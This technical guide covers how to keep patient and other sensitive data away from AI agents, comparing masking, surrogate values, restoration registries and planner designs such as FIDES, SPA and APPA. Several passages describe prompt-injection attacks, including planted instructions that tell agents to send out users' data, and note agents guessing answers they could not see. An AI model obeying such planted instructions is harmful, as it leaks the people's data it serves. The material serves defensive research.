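Ma and colleagues compared early and late restoration on 200 PrivacyLens tasks, using the same detector and registry. Late restoration left 1.6% of the protected values readable in the text released to the agent, and early restoration left 51.0%. This difference is largely expected, since early restoration puts the values into that text on purpose. The agent's final action, measured before any authorised restoration, is more informative. With no protection, it contained 13.7% of the identifiers, compared with 4.8% under early restoration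 and 2.7% under late restoration. A second agent, built on a larger model from another family, showed a similar gap.

In Ma and colleagues' tests, the agent scored 2.26 for helpfulness with late restoration and 2.15 with early restoration, on a scale from 0 to 3 and with overlapping margins of error. They describe late restoration as lowering helpfulness by 0.11 points, but it had the higher score. The unprotected agent scored 2.42, so hiding the values reduced helpfulness somewhat, but there is no sign that restoring them late reduced it further. The second agent also scored higher with late restoration, at 2.19 against 1.90.

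The clinic therefore has no reason to restore phone numbers any earlier than the moment of sending.

### What remains after the values are gone

Even if the detector works perfectly on a patient's email and replaces the name and the diagnosis, the remaining text can still reveal roughly what the diagnosis was. For example, any nurse could infer it from mentions of dialysis three times a week and a low-potassium diet.

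Ma and colleagues tested how often this happens. One of them read 102 masked texts, each paired with a sensitive fact, and judged whether a reader would still learn the fact from the text. The judge did not know which method had produced each text. In the judge's view, readers would always learn the fact when there was no protection. They would still learn it from 53% of the texts that Presidio had masked, 41% of those with false values, 35% of those from the trained classifier and 24% of those from the simple default detector. The default detector had also deleted 40% of the harmless text in that collection.

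These figures are rough because there were only 17 texts for each method. The 35%, for instance, could plausibly be anything from 12% to 59%. The judgments seem sound, because an independent reader who hadn't seen them agreed with 87% of them.

A language model given the same question did much worse. It called 81% of the facts inferable, compared with 58% for the human reader, and its agreement with the human was barely better than chance. Anyone who uses a model to measure how much can be inferred from masked text should first check a sample of its answers against human answers.

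Ma and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could recover removed values. They blanked out the most revealing value in each of 1,237 sensitive facts, then gave another model the masked text and four possible values of the same kind, such as four names or four amounts. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. When the trained classifier had removed the value, the model still picked the right one 64% of the time. Real attackers rarely have a list of four candidates, so this overstates the everyday danger, but it shows that deleting a word removes much less information than one might expect.

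### Placeholders or realistic false values?

Replacing a sensitive value with a surrogate, a realistic false value of the same type as the original, doesn't make it obvious that something is missing, as a label such as [PERSON_1] does. SurrogateShield turns "My name is Sarah Mitchell" into "My name is Ashley Wise", sends the query to the hosted model, and changes the name back in the reply.

Jathanna argues that surrogates preserve the meaning of a query better than placeholders do. Queries with surrogates scored 94.85% against the originals on BERTScore, which uses a language model to measure how similar two texts are in meaning. Queries with Presidio's placeholders scored 81.59%. In a separate test, a model tried to recover 196 hidden values. It recovered three from placeholders and none from surrogates.

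The BERTScore result is weaker than it looks, because it compares the altered question with the original and doesn't measure the answers. A made-up name naturally resembles a real name more than a bracketed label does, but similar questions can have different answers. If someone asks for a pharmacy near home and the software substitutes an address in another city, the reply will be fluent but useless. To avoid this, Jathanna made SurrogateShield change only the house number in such searches, by two to eight. The answer is then useful, but the hosted model receives the real street name. For sensitive topics such as HIV or domestic violence, SurrogateShield still uses a completely false address.

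Numbers are a more serious problem, as Yuan and colleagues had pointed out a month earlier. They were criticising systems that add random noise to values, but the objection applies to any realistic false number. Suppose Alice's balance becomes $1,500 and her rent $980. The cloud model can now subtract one from the other itself and answer $520. The registry can turn $1,500 back into $1,234, but it has no entry for $520, so Alice gets a wrong answer that looks reasonable. If the model sees the placeholders BALANCE and RENT instead, it has no numbers to subtract and must call the tool.

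In tests on school arithmetic problems, a cloud agent solved 86% when the numbers were masked and between 62% and 70% when noise had altered them. To do even that well with the altered numbers, the agent needed a warning in its instructions that they were false, and software that ran every calculation twice, once with the false numbers and once with the real ones. Without the second run, it solved at most 3.3%. Noise made much less difference on puzzles about family relationships, where the hidden values were names, because a false name doesn't change how people are related.

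Placeholders also did better than false values in tests on more realistic agent tasks, though less clearly. With false values, the two agents that Ma and colleagues tested scored 1.69 and 1.43 for helpfulness. With Presidio's placeholders, they scored 2.25 and 1.94. But the second agent's score fell to 1.40 when the trained classifier supplied the placeholders, so placeholders don't help if the detector removes too much of the surrounding text.

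Surrogates are better when the text has to read naturally or will be used to train other software. Sadani and Kumar replaced the personal data in a set of documents, then used the documents to train a model to find such data. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model scored 0.960 after training on the original documents, 0.656 after training on random false values, and 0.000 after training on placeholders, because the documents with placeholders contained no real-looking names. Surrogates can also mislead an attacker. In the four-candidate test, the largest attacking model identified 48.5% of the missing values when false values replaced them and about 64% when placeholders did. It sometimes rejected all four candidates because it treated the false value in the text as real.

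A clinic could reasonably use surrogates when translating a patient's letter of complaint or preparing training documents, but it should use placeholders when the agent has to calculate, compare values or call a tool.

Another reason to prefer placeholders for tool calls is that restoration can fail. If the harness fails to restore [PHONE_1], the messaging service rejects the call and somebody notices, but with a realistic false number, the reminder goes to whoever owns that number.

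Surrogates are also harder to restore in text the model has written. The model may shorten "Ashley Wise" to "Ashley", so the software must also look for parts of the name. But if it replaces every "Ashley", it will corrupt "Ashley County". SurrogateShield searches for the full name first and tries the parts only if it finds no full match. Jathanna saw no failures in testing but warns that the search could still miss a name that the reply rewords completely.

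### Following one person through a task

A complaint may mention a patient, her daughter and a nurse several times each. If every mention gets a new reference, the agent can't tell who did what. PAAC therefore gives the same value the same reference throughout a task, and the other systems do the same within a document or conversation.

A stable reference lets the agent connect everything it reads about a person, including details the clinic would rather keep separate. Suppose [PATIENT_7] has an oncology appointment on Monday, a wig fitting on Wednesday and a session with a counsellor on Friday. Each entry reveals little, but together they describe someone's illness. Anyone who can link one entry to a real person, perhaps using outside information, learns the rest.

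The longer a reference stays in use, the greater the risk that someone can use it to link records about the same person. Sadani and Kumar reuse each false name across their whole collection of documents. This saves time because the small model has to invent each name only once, but anyone holding the collection can find every document that contains the same false name. Ma and colleagues instead create new references for each session. They warn that if references were reused across sessions, a leaked log could let someone link a person's tasks without seeing a real value.

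Names also don't reliably identify people. If the software assigns references by name, two patients called John Smith become one person, and the agent may put one man's allergy in the other's summary. A patient recorded as both "J. Smith" and "John Smith" may become two people. The software can also mix people up by giving them the same surrogate. In an early version of Sadani and Kumar's system, the small model replaced a Chinese, a Japanese and a German name with "Alice Johnson", which it had copied from an example in its instructions, so nobody could have restored the original names correctly. SurrogateShield checks that each new surrogate is unique within the session.

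The clinic can avoid most of this in structured data by using its own patient numbers to assign references. It can then choose how long each reference lasts. An agent that summarises one patient's complaint needs the same reference throughout that complaint and a new one for the next. The reminder agent doesn't need to link a patient's appointments, so each appointment can have its own reference. To avoid sending someone two messages on the same day, the clinic can use ordinary code to compare patient numbers outside the agent's context.

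### The registry as a target

The registry gathers the sensitive values into one list, so an attacker who obtains it doesn't have to search thousands of emails for them. Anyone who obtains both the registry and the masked text can undo all of the masking.

Ma and colleagues recommend keeping the registry away from the agent's prompts, search indexes and general logs. They also advise encrypting it, issuing permissions to restore values that expire quickly and cover only one session, recording every restoration, and deleting the entries soon after the task ends. They then worked out what an attacker would get from different parts of their design:

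| What the attacker obtains | Values recovered in that session | Values recovered in other sessions |
|---|---|---|
| The references only | 0% | 0% |
| The log of restorations | 0% | 0% |
| Half of one session's registry | 50% | 0% |
| One session's whole registry, or permission to use it | 100% | 0% |
| The master secret | 100% | 100% |

These figures come from a model of the design that assumes sessions are isolated from each other, so they don't show that a real system would be secure. They do support keeping separate registries, because a thief who steals today's reminder session gets today's phone numbers but not yesterday's, unless the master secret is stolen too. That secret should therefore be kept in specialised hardware or a dedicated secret store, as Ma and colleagues suggest, and not on the server that runs the agent.

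SurrogateShield keeps its registry on the user's computer. It encrypts a separate file for each conversation and derives all the keys from one device secret. Jathanna says that this protects against a lost device or another user of the same machine, but not against malicious software with full control of the computer. However, the device secret is an ordinary file on the same disk, guarded only by access permissions, so a thief who can read the entire disk could derive every key. The owner should therefore encrypt the disk as well. SurrogateShield also saves a copy of each conversation with the real values restored, which needs at least as much protection as the registry.

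An operator can also lose the registry. If a file is corrupted, SurrogateShield treats it as empty and can no longer turn the conversation's surrogates back into the originals. A backup would solve this but would create another copy to guard. For the clinic's reminders, a backup isn't worth having, because the real numbers are still in the patient table.

An attacker may not need to steal the registry if they can persuade the agent to use it. In 74 simulated banking and office-messaging tasks, Ma and colleagues planted instructions telling the agent to send the user's data to an attacker. The attack succeeded in 74% of the tasks without protection. It succeeded in 64% when the software restored values only for recipients the user had named, but with so few tasks that difference could be due to chance. The restriction's main benefit is that the attacker usually receives a placeholder instead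 of an account number.

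## Which tasks can be done without looking, and what does hiding cost?

The clinic's agent can send a reminder to [PHONE_1] because the right action is the same whatever number it stands for. Other tasks depend on the hidden content. If the clinic asks the agent to answer every patient who wants to cancel, something has to read the patients' emails to find out which patients those are.

Costa and colleagues define the difference exactly. A task is data-independent if one sequence of tool calls, ending in one final response, solves it whatever the data says. If no single sequence works for all the data the agent might meet, the task is data-dependent. Let D be the set of all states the data could be in, and S(d) the set of plans that solve the task when the data is in state d. The task is data-independent when

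⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅, taken over every d in D

At least one plan works in every case. A plan can contain references, so "send the reminder to [PHONE_1]" counts as the same plan for every phone number.

The clinic only needs to consider how the hidden fields might vary, because the agent can read the rest. Reminders depend on appointment times, but the agent can see those. An agent that can only pass references along can complete data-independent tasks, but it can complete other tasks only by luck.

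### Forwarding, summarising and deciding

Forwarding three emails to a colleague on Slack, the earlier example of passing a reference, is data-independent.

Summarising the emails first adds a step, because somebody has to read them to write the summary. In FIDES, the agent gives this job to a quarantined model through a tool called `query_llm`:

```
read_emails(number=3)                          -> #read_emails_0
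query_llm("Summarize ...", #read_emails_0)     -> #query_llm_0
send_message(to=colleague, message=#query_llm_0)
```

The agent reads neither the emails nor the summary. The task is still data-independent, because these three calls are correct whatever the emails contain. But the agent can't check the summary, and an email could contain an instruction for the quarantined model to return an empty one.

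The third task is to create a calendar event only if one of the emails asks for a meeting. Now the correct calls depend on the content, so the agent has to learn something about it. FIDES can limit what it learns to one yes or no:

```
read_emails(number=3)                                        -> #read_emails_0
query_llm("Is there a meeting request?", #read_emails_0,
          output=yes/no)                                     -> #query_llm_0
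inspect(#query_llm_0)                                        -> yes
query_llm("Extract the details", #read_emails_0,
          output=event details)                              -> #query_llm_1
set_event(#query_llm_1)
```

The agent learns that somebody wants a meeting, but not who, when or why. If the emails might require different actions, the quarantined model can instead choose from a fixed list, such as "schedule a meeting", "send an out-of-office reply" or "forward the email".

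### How much an answer can carry

A choice among *n* options carries at most log₂ *n* bits of information. A yes or no therefore carries at most one bit, and a choice from a list of three about 1.6. Free text has no fixed limit. FIDES orders the types of answer accordingly:

yes/no ⊑ choice from a fixed list ⊑ free text

It records the type in the data's label, alongside the confidentiality and integrity labels. An operator can then let the agent create a calendar event based on an untrusted yes or no, but not after the agent has read untrusted free text. Constrained decoding enforces the type, so the quarantined model cannot write a paragraph when the agent asked for a yes or no.

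This ordering works well against planted instructions. A hostile email might cause a false "yes" and an unwanted calendar event, but a one-bit answer can't contain a command to forward the whole mailbox.

Limiting the size of answers works less well for secrets, because one bit can be the entire secret. "Does this patient have HIV?" and "Does this patient want to cancel?" both have yes-or-no answers, but the clinic must withhold the first answer and can safely reveal the second. The clinic therefore has to judge each permitted question by its meaning as well as the size of its answer, and remember that many small answers can add up.

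### What FIDES completed in tests

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in simulated office workspace, travel, banking and Slack settings. They classified the tasks by hand, counting 26 as data-independent (no reading needed), 51 as data-independent with the help of a quarantined model, and 20 as data-dependent. Only 5% of the workspace tasks are data-dependent, compared with about 43% in Slack and 44% in banking, where many tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it.

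They compared three planners. The basic planner reads every tool result, the variable-passing planner handles hidden data only by reference, and FIDES adds the quarantined model and `inspect`. The table shows the share of tasks each completed with no attack under way and no policy checks, first with GPT-4o and then with o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI:

| Setting | Basic | Variable-passing | FIDES |
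|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% / 70.0% | 47.5% / 24.5% | 63.5% / 77.5% |
| Travel | 70.0% / 82.0% | 43.0% / 2.0% | 50.0% / 75.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% / 96.2% | 57.4% / 28.8% | 65.0% / 78.8% |
| Slack | 93.3% / 87.6% | 38.1% / 17.2% | 63.8% / 79.0% |

Across the four settings, FIDES scored on average 23.7 percentage points lower than the basic planner with GPT-4o, but only 6.3 points lower with o1. GPT-4o could use the quarantined model correctly but didn't do so consistently. Both models are old now, so the GPT-4o figure in particular is a poor guide to how much hiding data lowers performance today.

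The variable-passing planner did worse with o1 than with GPT-4o, even though o1 is the better model, probably because o1 guessed less. No travel task can be done by passing references alone, so without guessing the planner should score close to zero on these tasks. Yet it scored 43.0% with GPT-4o. Costa and colleagues found that it sometimes picked the right hotel without seeing any ratings. In a banking task, it had to find the price of a New Year's gift and reported the only payment made on 1 January.

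With policy checks on, the software blocks consequential actions, such as payments, once the agent has read untrusted text. The checks reduced the basic planner's task completion most. With the checks on, FIDES completed more tasks than the basic planner, by an average of 8 points with GPT-4o and 16 with o1.

The clinic should be careful about applying these results to patient data, because the tests hid only untrusted data, such as the body of an email, and not confidential data. A privacy rule would hide different fields, so the agent might complete fewer or more tasks. FIDES could also use `inspect`, so its scores can include tasks where it read the hidden text. If the clinic doesn't allow `inspect` on diagnoses, its agent would fail tasks that require reading them.

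The evaluated planner also did not use constrained answers, because Costa and colleagues found them unnecessary for most AgentDojo tasks. In one travel task, the agent had the quarantined model judge a hotel's rating, revealed the answer, "true", and made the booking. The software did not guarantee that the answer would be a single word. The results therefore don't show how well agents perform when they can learn only a yes or no.

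### Newer models and higher bills

A later Microsoft study, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), ran AgentDojo again with newer models. With GPT-5, and assuming a person approved any action the checks would block, the basic agent completed 72.3% of tasks and FIDES completed 78.9%. Hiding untrusted text no longer reduced the number of completed tasks, at least when the agent could still choose to reveal it.

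The gap between systems was wider when nobody was available to approve anything. The basic agent with label checks completed 43.4% of tasks, FIDES 57.1%, and a new system called PRUDENTIA 72.7%. PRUDENTIA tells the agent about the labels and rules. Before the agent reveals a variable, it must explain why it needs the contents and which tools it will call afterwards. Agents often reveal data they don't need, and planning first seems to prevent much of that.

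Hiding data can even help an agent complete more tasks. Kolluri and colleagues also tested PRUDENTIA on WASP, a benchmark in which an agent posts a comment or upvotes a post on a simulated website while other users' text contains planted commands. The agent doesn't need that text, so PRUDENTIA kept it hidden. With all four models tested, PRUDENTIA completed at least as many tasks as the basic agent. On the simulated Reddit with o4-mini, it completed 63.9% of tasks, compared with 36.1% for the basic agent, because the planted commands never reached the agent and so couldn't disrupt its work.

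The extra steps cost money. With GPT-4o, a task cost 1.6 to 4.3 times as much in FIDES as with the basic agent and its label checks, depending on the setting, and 3.8 to 10.3 times as much in PRUDENTIA. The amounts were small, averaging at most 6.3 cents per task, and Kolluri and colleagues had not tried to reduce them. The extra steps also take time, which may matter more to a clinic than the money.

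### Writing the whole plan first

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, August 2026) hides all tool results from the planner, which writes one complete plan for each request before any tool runs. The plan can retrieve a stored result, call a tool, query a quarantined model, display something to the user, branch on a condition, or loop over a list. Software checks the labels throughout the plan, and ordinary code then carries it out.

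Because a plan can branch, SPA can handle some data-dependent tasks without revealing anything about the data to the planner. For the meeting task, the plan can create the event if the quarantined model finds a request and do nothing otherwise. Code checks the quarantined model's answer, so even a yes or no stays out of the planner's context. This suits secrets better than giving the planner the yes or no, although anyone who can see the calendar can still tell which branch ran. SPA can't handle a task whose next steps nobody can list beforehand, such as "do everything on my to-do list".

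Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo with GPT-5.4 nano, a small model. Adding label checks lowered task completion from 53.0% to 29.0% and the attack success rate from 0.4% to zero. With the checks on, about 53% of runs ended in a rejected plan, usually because the plan passed untrusted data to a tool that required trusted input. SPA does not send rejected plans back to the planner for revision, so one violation ends the task.

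The fall from 53.0% to 29.0% comes from distrusting outside data, because the planner saw no tool results in either condition. Another test in the same paper comes closer to measuring the effect of hiding data. It split each AgentDojo task into two to five requests, so that later requests needed results from earlier ones. Without label checks, SPA completed 65.9% of these tasks when the planner could see the stored values, and 62.5% when it could see only their structure and a description. The planner writes each description before the tool runs, so the description cannot contain the result. When a suitable stored result existed, the planner retrieved it 95.4% of the time.

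The average loss of 3.4 points is far below the 21 to 31 that PAAC lost under its strictest masking, but SPA had already hidden fresh tool results in both conditions. The effect also varied widely by domain. Hiding stored values lowered completion from 81.3% to 56.2% in banking and raised it from 50.0% to 70.0% in travel. With only 16 banking tasks and 20 travel tasks, some of this is probably chance, but a clinic shouldn't assume that its own completion rate would fall by only three points.

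Hiding the tools' names and descriptions from the planner as well reduced completion much more, to 14.1% on the original tasks, even without label checks. This was mostly because the software couldn't match the planner's invented tools to the real ones.

### Reading in a separate branch

Under the cautious labelling rule described earlier, one confidential value in the context can block every later message, even a harmless one, a problem engineers call label creep.

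In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated label creep in groups of agents without running a language model. They measured the share of tool calls that brought in sensitive data or ran in a context already marked as sensitive. As tasks grew from 4 to 20 tool calls, most arrangements fell further behind an ideal one in which agents pass data directly to those that need it. Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents helped, but no arrangement removed the problem.

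When APPA, another system, refuses a tool call, it also lists what would make the call acceptable (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026). The agent might have to complete an earlier step, get approval for that one call, or run the data through an approved tool that removes personal details. It can also open a child branch, a temporary copy of the conversation that reads the sensitive data in the agent's place.

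Before the child reads anything, the agent fixes the form of the child's answer, for example a ticket number plus a severity and a component, each chosen from a list. The form cannot include free text. The software checks the answer against the form, passes it back and discards the rest of the child's conversation. A hostile document can still make the child choose a false value, because the software checks only the form. A valid answer can still be confidential, so the operator has to decide who may see it. The child is still a language model reading the data, so, like a quarantined model, it may have to run on the clinic's own machines.

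Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA with three recent models on Bench-Corp, a set of 20 office workflows. With APPA's protections on, no attack succeeded and the agent completed 88% to 90% of runs, depending on the model, compared with 90% to 92.5% with the protections off. With GPT-5.6 Luna, completion fell from 88% to 56.5% without child branches, and to 35% when the agent couldn't carry out the suggested remedies. Refusing unsafe calls therefore has little effect on completion only if the agent has another way to finish the task.

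These results favor APPA because its developers designed Bench-Corp to exercise its features. Two FIDES set-ups completed only 36% to 46% of the same runs, but their policies left out many of the rules that Bench-Corp tests. On AgentThreatBench, which others built, APPA completed 64.2% to 76.7% of the runs, 14 to 28 points below an unprotected agent. Part of this loss comes from the scoring, because in three of the tasks a correct answer in the restricted form usually failed for lacking the exact phrase the scorer required.

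Kravchenko and colleagues left AgentDojo out because its tasks typically end soon after the agent reads something, so label creep has no later steps to block. The AgentDojo results above therefore probably understate how much label creep limits an agent that reads sensitive data early in a long job.

### Why Salesforce turned masking off

Salesforce's *LLM Data Masking* explains why the company disabled masking in Agentforce, its platform for business agents. Salesforce's masking uses surrogates, as SurrogateShield does. The company says that masking added delay and interfered with the agents' planning and actions, and that many customers reported less accurate responses. It gives no figures for these effects.

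Its example is an agent that looks up a customer account and lists similar ones. To make the comparison itself, the agent needs the first account's real details, since false ones would lead it to the wrong matches. Alternatively, it could pass a reference to the account to a search tool that reads the details and compares accounts inside the database, so the model wouldn't have to see them. Building such a tool for every request a customer might make is a lot of work, which may be why a company with a general-purpose product chose differently.

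Salesforce keeps masking on for simpler features, such as drafting service replies and summarising fields. For Agentforce, it relies on access controls, guardrails and agreements that model providers will not retain customer data. It also announced plans to run Anthropic's models inside its own protected network. That would help a customer whose rules forbid sending data to an outside model provider, but not one whose rules forbid the agent from reading the data.

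### Checking a task in advance

The definition of data independence suggests a test that a clinic can do on paper. Take two invented patients whose records match in everything the agent may see and differ in the hidden fields. Write down what a perfect assistant would do for each, using references where possible, and compare the two plans:

| How the plans differ | What the task needs | Example |
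|---|---|---|
| They don't | References | Send an appointment reminder |
| Only in text based on the hidden data | A quarantined model that may read the data | Summarise a complaint for the practice manager |
| In which of a few known steps comes next | Code that branches, or a restricted answer | Send fasting instructions if the blood test requires them |
| In steps that nobody can list beforehand | A person or model with permission to read the data | Do whatever a patient's letter asks |

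Many jobs combine several of these. If only one step requires reading the data, the clinic can move that step into a separate branch or leave it until last, so that it doesn't restrict the other steps.

The clinic should then run the agent on invented records, once with the fields visible and once with them hidden, and compare how many tasks it finishes. The records must vary enough that the agent can't succeed by guessing. If only one invented patient has a blood test that day, an agent that can't see which tests require fasting may still send the instructions to the right person.

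## How can an agent analyse records through code without reading them?

Suppose the clinic's manager asks which departments had the most missed appointments last year. The answer depends on every record, so the agent can't produce it by passing references, and a quarantined model would have to read tens of thousands of rows. An ordinary program can count the missed appointments in a second, and in a code-mediated session the agent can write that program without reading the rows.

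How much the agent learns depends on what comes back after the program runs.

### When the agent's program decides what to show

Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* (November 2025) describes a permissive version of this approach. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is an open standard for connecting agents to tools and data. Agents normally call MCP tools one at a time, so to attach a meeting transcript to a customer's record, the model must read the transcript and then write it out again in full in the next tool call. For a two-hour meeting, that can add 50,000 tokens, the word fragments providers use to measure and charge for text.

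Anthropic suggests letting the agent write a program that calls the tools. Intermediate results then stay where the program runs, and the agent sees only what the program prints or returns. In one example, the agent copies customers' contact details from a spreadsheet to Salesforce. In simplified form, its program is:

```
sheet = get_sheet("abc123")
for row in sheet.rows:
    update_record(row.salesforce_id,
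                  email=row.email, phone=row.phone, name=row.name)
print("Updated", len(sheet.rows), "leads")
```

The agent reads only the last line's output, which contains the number of customers.

But the agent could also print the rows, perhaps to check that it has the right columns. For more sensitive work, Anthropic therefore adds a second layer, in which the MCP client (the part of the harness that communicates with the tools) replaces personal details with references. The printed rows then contain [EMAIL_1], [PHONE_1] and [NAME_1]. When the program passes a reference to another tool, the client restores the real value.

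This works well for copying but less well for analysis. The client restores values only at the next tool call, so the program apparently handles references too. No program can calculate an average from [AGE_1] and [AGE_2]. To answer the manager's question, the clinic would have to give the program real values and mask only its output.

Without the second layer, the agent's own code determines what the agent sees, and real data can easily get through. In another of Anthropic's examples, the agent filters a 10,000-row spreadsheet for pending orders, prints the number it found, and then prints the first five in full for review. Printing five rows instead of 10,000 saves many tokens, but if the rows were patients' records, having five in the context would still be a breach. This can happen without the agent misbehaving, because looking at a few rows is a normal programming habit.

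### A boundary that the agent's program cannot open

In *Metadata-Driven AI*, Pawlak, Sulejmani and Cabot (2026) give that decision to ordinary software instead. The software prepares a description of the data (metadata) and sends it to the model with the user's question. The model writes a program, and the software runs it beside the data and sends the result to the user. By default, nothing goes back to the model.

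Their main example uses a public table of 10,000 reports of aircraft hitting wildlife, with 14 columns and a size of 1.2 MB. A user asks which five species caused the highest total damage cost, and how many strikes each accounts for. The software describes the table in 4,018 bytes, including lines like these:

```
Rows: 10000
Flight Date: text, 3625 distinct values (e.g. "1990-01-08", ...)
Wildlife Species: category, ["American crow", ..., "Canada goose", ...]
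Cost Total $: number, range 0 to 7043545
```

From this, the model writes a program that works as follows:

```
for each row:
    add 1 to the strike count for the row's species
    add the row's total cost to that species' cost (0 if blank)
return the five species with the highest cost
```

The program runs in an isolated part of the user's browser and calculates that Canada geese cost the most, at $15.4 million over 190 strikes. The user sees this result, but the model doesn't. If the user wants a chart, the model writes a new program from the same description.

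The software also saves the program and can run it on next year's reports without a model. It first checks that the columns the program needs are still there. This check would catch a renamed column but not a change from dollars to thousands of dollars, which would produce a plausible wrong answer. A saved program also helps a clinic that wants the same report every month, because later runs cannot leak anything to a model.

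An agent with unrestricted code could be just as discreet, as Pawlak and colleagues acknowledge, but nothing in its design would guarantee it.

### What the description gives away

Pawlak and colleagues measured how much their software sent to the model for four public datasets:

| Dataset | Rows | Data | Description | Data ÷ description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird strikes | 10,000 | 1,213,329 bytes | 4,018 bytes | 302 |
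| Seattle weather | 1,461 | 48,219 bytes | 361 bytes | 134 |
| Disasters | 803 | 18,840 bytes | 318 bytes | 59 |
| Gapminder health and income | 187 | 8,605 bytes | 409 bytes | 21 |

These ratios are good for estimating cost, but they are a poor guide to privacy because a 4,018-byte description can hold more than 400 phone numbers like 555-0142.

The software also includes real values in the description: the lowest and highest value in each numeric column, every value in a text column with at most 50 different ones, and three examples from any other text column. That is harmless for bird-strike data. On the clinic's patient table, the same rules could reveal to the model the oldest patient's age, three names, three phone numbers and, if there were 50 or fewer different diagnoses, all of them.

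Column names, like the names of references, can be sensitive. *MaskSQL* (2025) gives the example of a doctor who asks a remote model to write a database query. The prompt reveals a table called "Patients" with a column called "hiv_status", and perhaps the value "positive". MaskSQL replaces these names and values with abstract symbols before sending the prompt, but then has to correct errors that the symbols cause. The user's question can also leak data, for instance if the user pastes in part of a record. Pawlak and colleagues point out that because the software holds the data, it can check the question against the records and refuse to send a match.

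Documents are harder to describe than tables. In a project that extracted holdings from bank statements, Pawlak and colleagues had to send the model the full text of a sample statement because they could not convey the layout any other way. Their customer chose non-critical statements from its own records for this. A clinic could instead write a fictitious referral letter in the usual layout.

The clinic can also write the description without consulting the patients' data. The model needs a description of how the table records a diagnosis, but the clinic can give it a published list of diagnosis codes instead of the codes in its own patients' records.

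If even the description is too sensitive to send out, the clinic can run the model on its own computer. Pawlak and colleagues tested whether a small model could write the programs. Qwen3-8B, running on a laptop, passed all three tasks in all three attempts and took about 23 seconds per program. One larger cloud model matched it, while another failed some attempts. This is weak evidence because every task used the disasters table, which has only three columns. In the bank-statement project, a smaller model repeatedly chose rows by keywords in their labels when it should have used the document's structure.

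### Writing a program without seeing the data

A column called "status" might record a missed appointment as "missed", "no-show" or "DNA" (did not attend), and the model can't tell which from the column's name. *Probing Ambiguity* (2026) measured the effect of withholding the data from two systems that turn questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. One system's scores fell by about 7%. The other had learned to rely on the data, and its scores fell by 19% to 22%. A good description reduces this loss but may not remove it.

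The model also loses the chance to repair its program. Coding agents normally run a program, read the error message and try again. *DatalogBench* (2026) tests how well models write programs in Datalog, a logic-based query language. Claude Opus 5 solved 64.2% of the tasks when it answered directly and 86.8% as an agent that could run its programs on one example dataset. In *ORCA* (2026), which tests the translation of data-science code, a similar change raised Claude Opus 4.6's score only from 43.3% to 49.0%.

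Those agents received error messages and extra attempts together, so the gains don't show which of the two helped. Necula (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?*, separated them. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote programs to answer 30 questions using data from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office. Necula ran each question three times in four conditions:

| What the model received | Answers exactly right |
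|---|---|
| The question and the dataset's name | 27.8% |
| Also a description of the dataset and its codes | 51.1% |
| Also up to three attempts, with cleaned-up error messages | 76.7% |
| The description and up to three attempts, with no error messages | 76.7% |

In the last condition, the software resent the original request whenever a program failed, without reporting the failure to the model, and the model did just as well. A clinic can therefore try this before it considers letting error messages through.

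The result may not hold for harder programs. Fifteen of the 90 single-attempt runs with a description failed only because the program imported a module that the safety checker banned, a mistake that a fresh attempt can easily avoid. A long program with one obscure bug seems more likely to need the error message. The experiment was also small, so the true effect of error messages could be a gain or loss of about 13 percentage points.

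More attempts don't help when a program runs but gives a wrong answer. In both conditions with three attempts, more than a fifth of the programs that ran gave a wrong answer. An agent that sees an average age of 1,974 may realise that it has averaged the years of birth, but if the result goes only to the manager, the manager has to notice the mistake.

### What an error message can contain

*FACTS* (Yuan, Shabani and Liu, 2025) describes a system that summarises tables while sending outside models only the column names and types. When a model wrote the queries in a single step, 83.2% of them ran. When several models reviewed each draft and the system returned the results of failed attempts, every query ran.

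However, those results include error messages, and a database's error messages can contain its data, just as a messaging service's can. If a query tries to convert the clinic's notes column to a number, the database might return an error saying that it cannot convert "ring 555-0199 after chemo". Compiler errors also contain source code, which matters when the agent may not read that code.

Syntax error messages are safe to return to the agent because software can find these errors before the program touches any data. Pawlak and colleagues' software returns them automatically, with one retry by default. It withholds messages from running programs unless the application's developer passes them on, and it does not yet remove sensitive values from the messages it passes on.

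For other errors, the clinic could return an error type from a fixed list, such as "missing column" or "wrong data type". Even that isn't completely safe, because an agent could write a program that fails only if a particular patient has HIV.

A better solution is to let the agent debug its program on invented records, where it can read every row and every error. The agents in *DatalogBench* improved by practising on one example dataset. But of the roughly 130 programs per run that worked perfectly on the example, 15 to 17 failed on other data. The clinic should therefore provide several invented tables, with blanks, odd dates and misspelt departments.

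### How medical researchers already do this

Medical researchers developed these methods for human analysts. *OpenSAFELY* (Nab, Schaffer and colleagues, 2024) describes a platform for research on the primary-care records of more than 99% of England's population. Researchers specify the data they need, and the software generates dummy records with the same structure. They write and test their code on the dummy records, then submit it to run on the real ones. They can see aggregated results, such as tables and graphs, but not the patient data. Somebody checks the results by hand before they leave the secure environment, and a public log lists all the code run on the real data.

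The dummy records are independent of the real ones, so they reveal nothing about any patient. They also don't reproduce relationships in the real data, such as the one between age and illness. Nab and colleagues acknowledge that researchers may find it slower and harder to solve problems this way.

DataSHIELD, a system that began in 2009, sends analysis commands to servers at the institutions that hold the data. *dsSynthetic*, which describes an add-on for DataSHIELD, reports the same difficulty with debugging and offers synthetic data that imitates the statistical patterns in the real records. Synthetic data is more realistic for testing, but OpenSAFELY's developers rejected it because it is derived from real patients' records. Dummy records are safer for an agent that may not read patient data in any form.

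OpenSAFELY's researchers can look at a table inside the secure environment before anyone checks it for release. An agent that runs on a hosted model needs a stricter arrangement, in which the table is checked before it enters the context. Because an agent may run dozens of queries, this check has to be mostly automatic.

### Returning nothing

The strictest output gate returns no results to the agent, as in the bird-strike example. The agent then can't use the results to choose its next step, but it can still write a report. FACTS has the model write a query and a text template, such as "The three accounts with the highest savings balances are" followed by blanks. Ordinary code runs the query and fills in the blanks.

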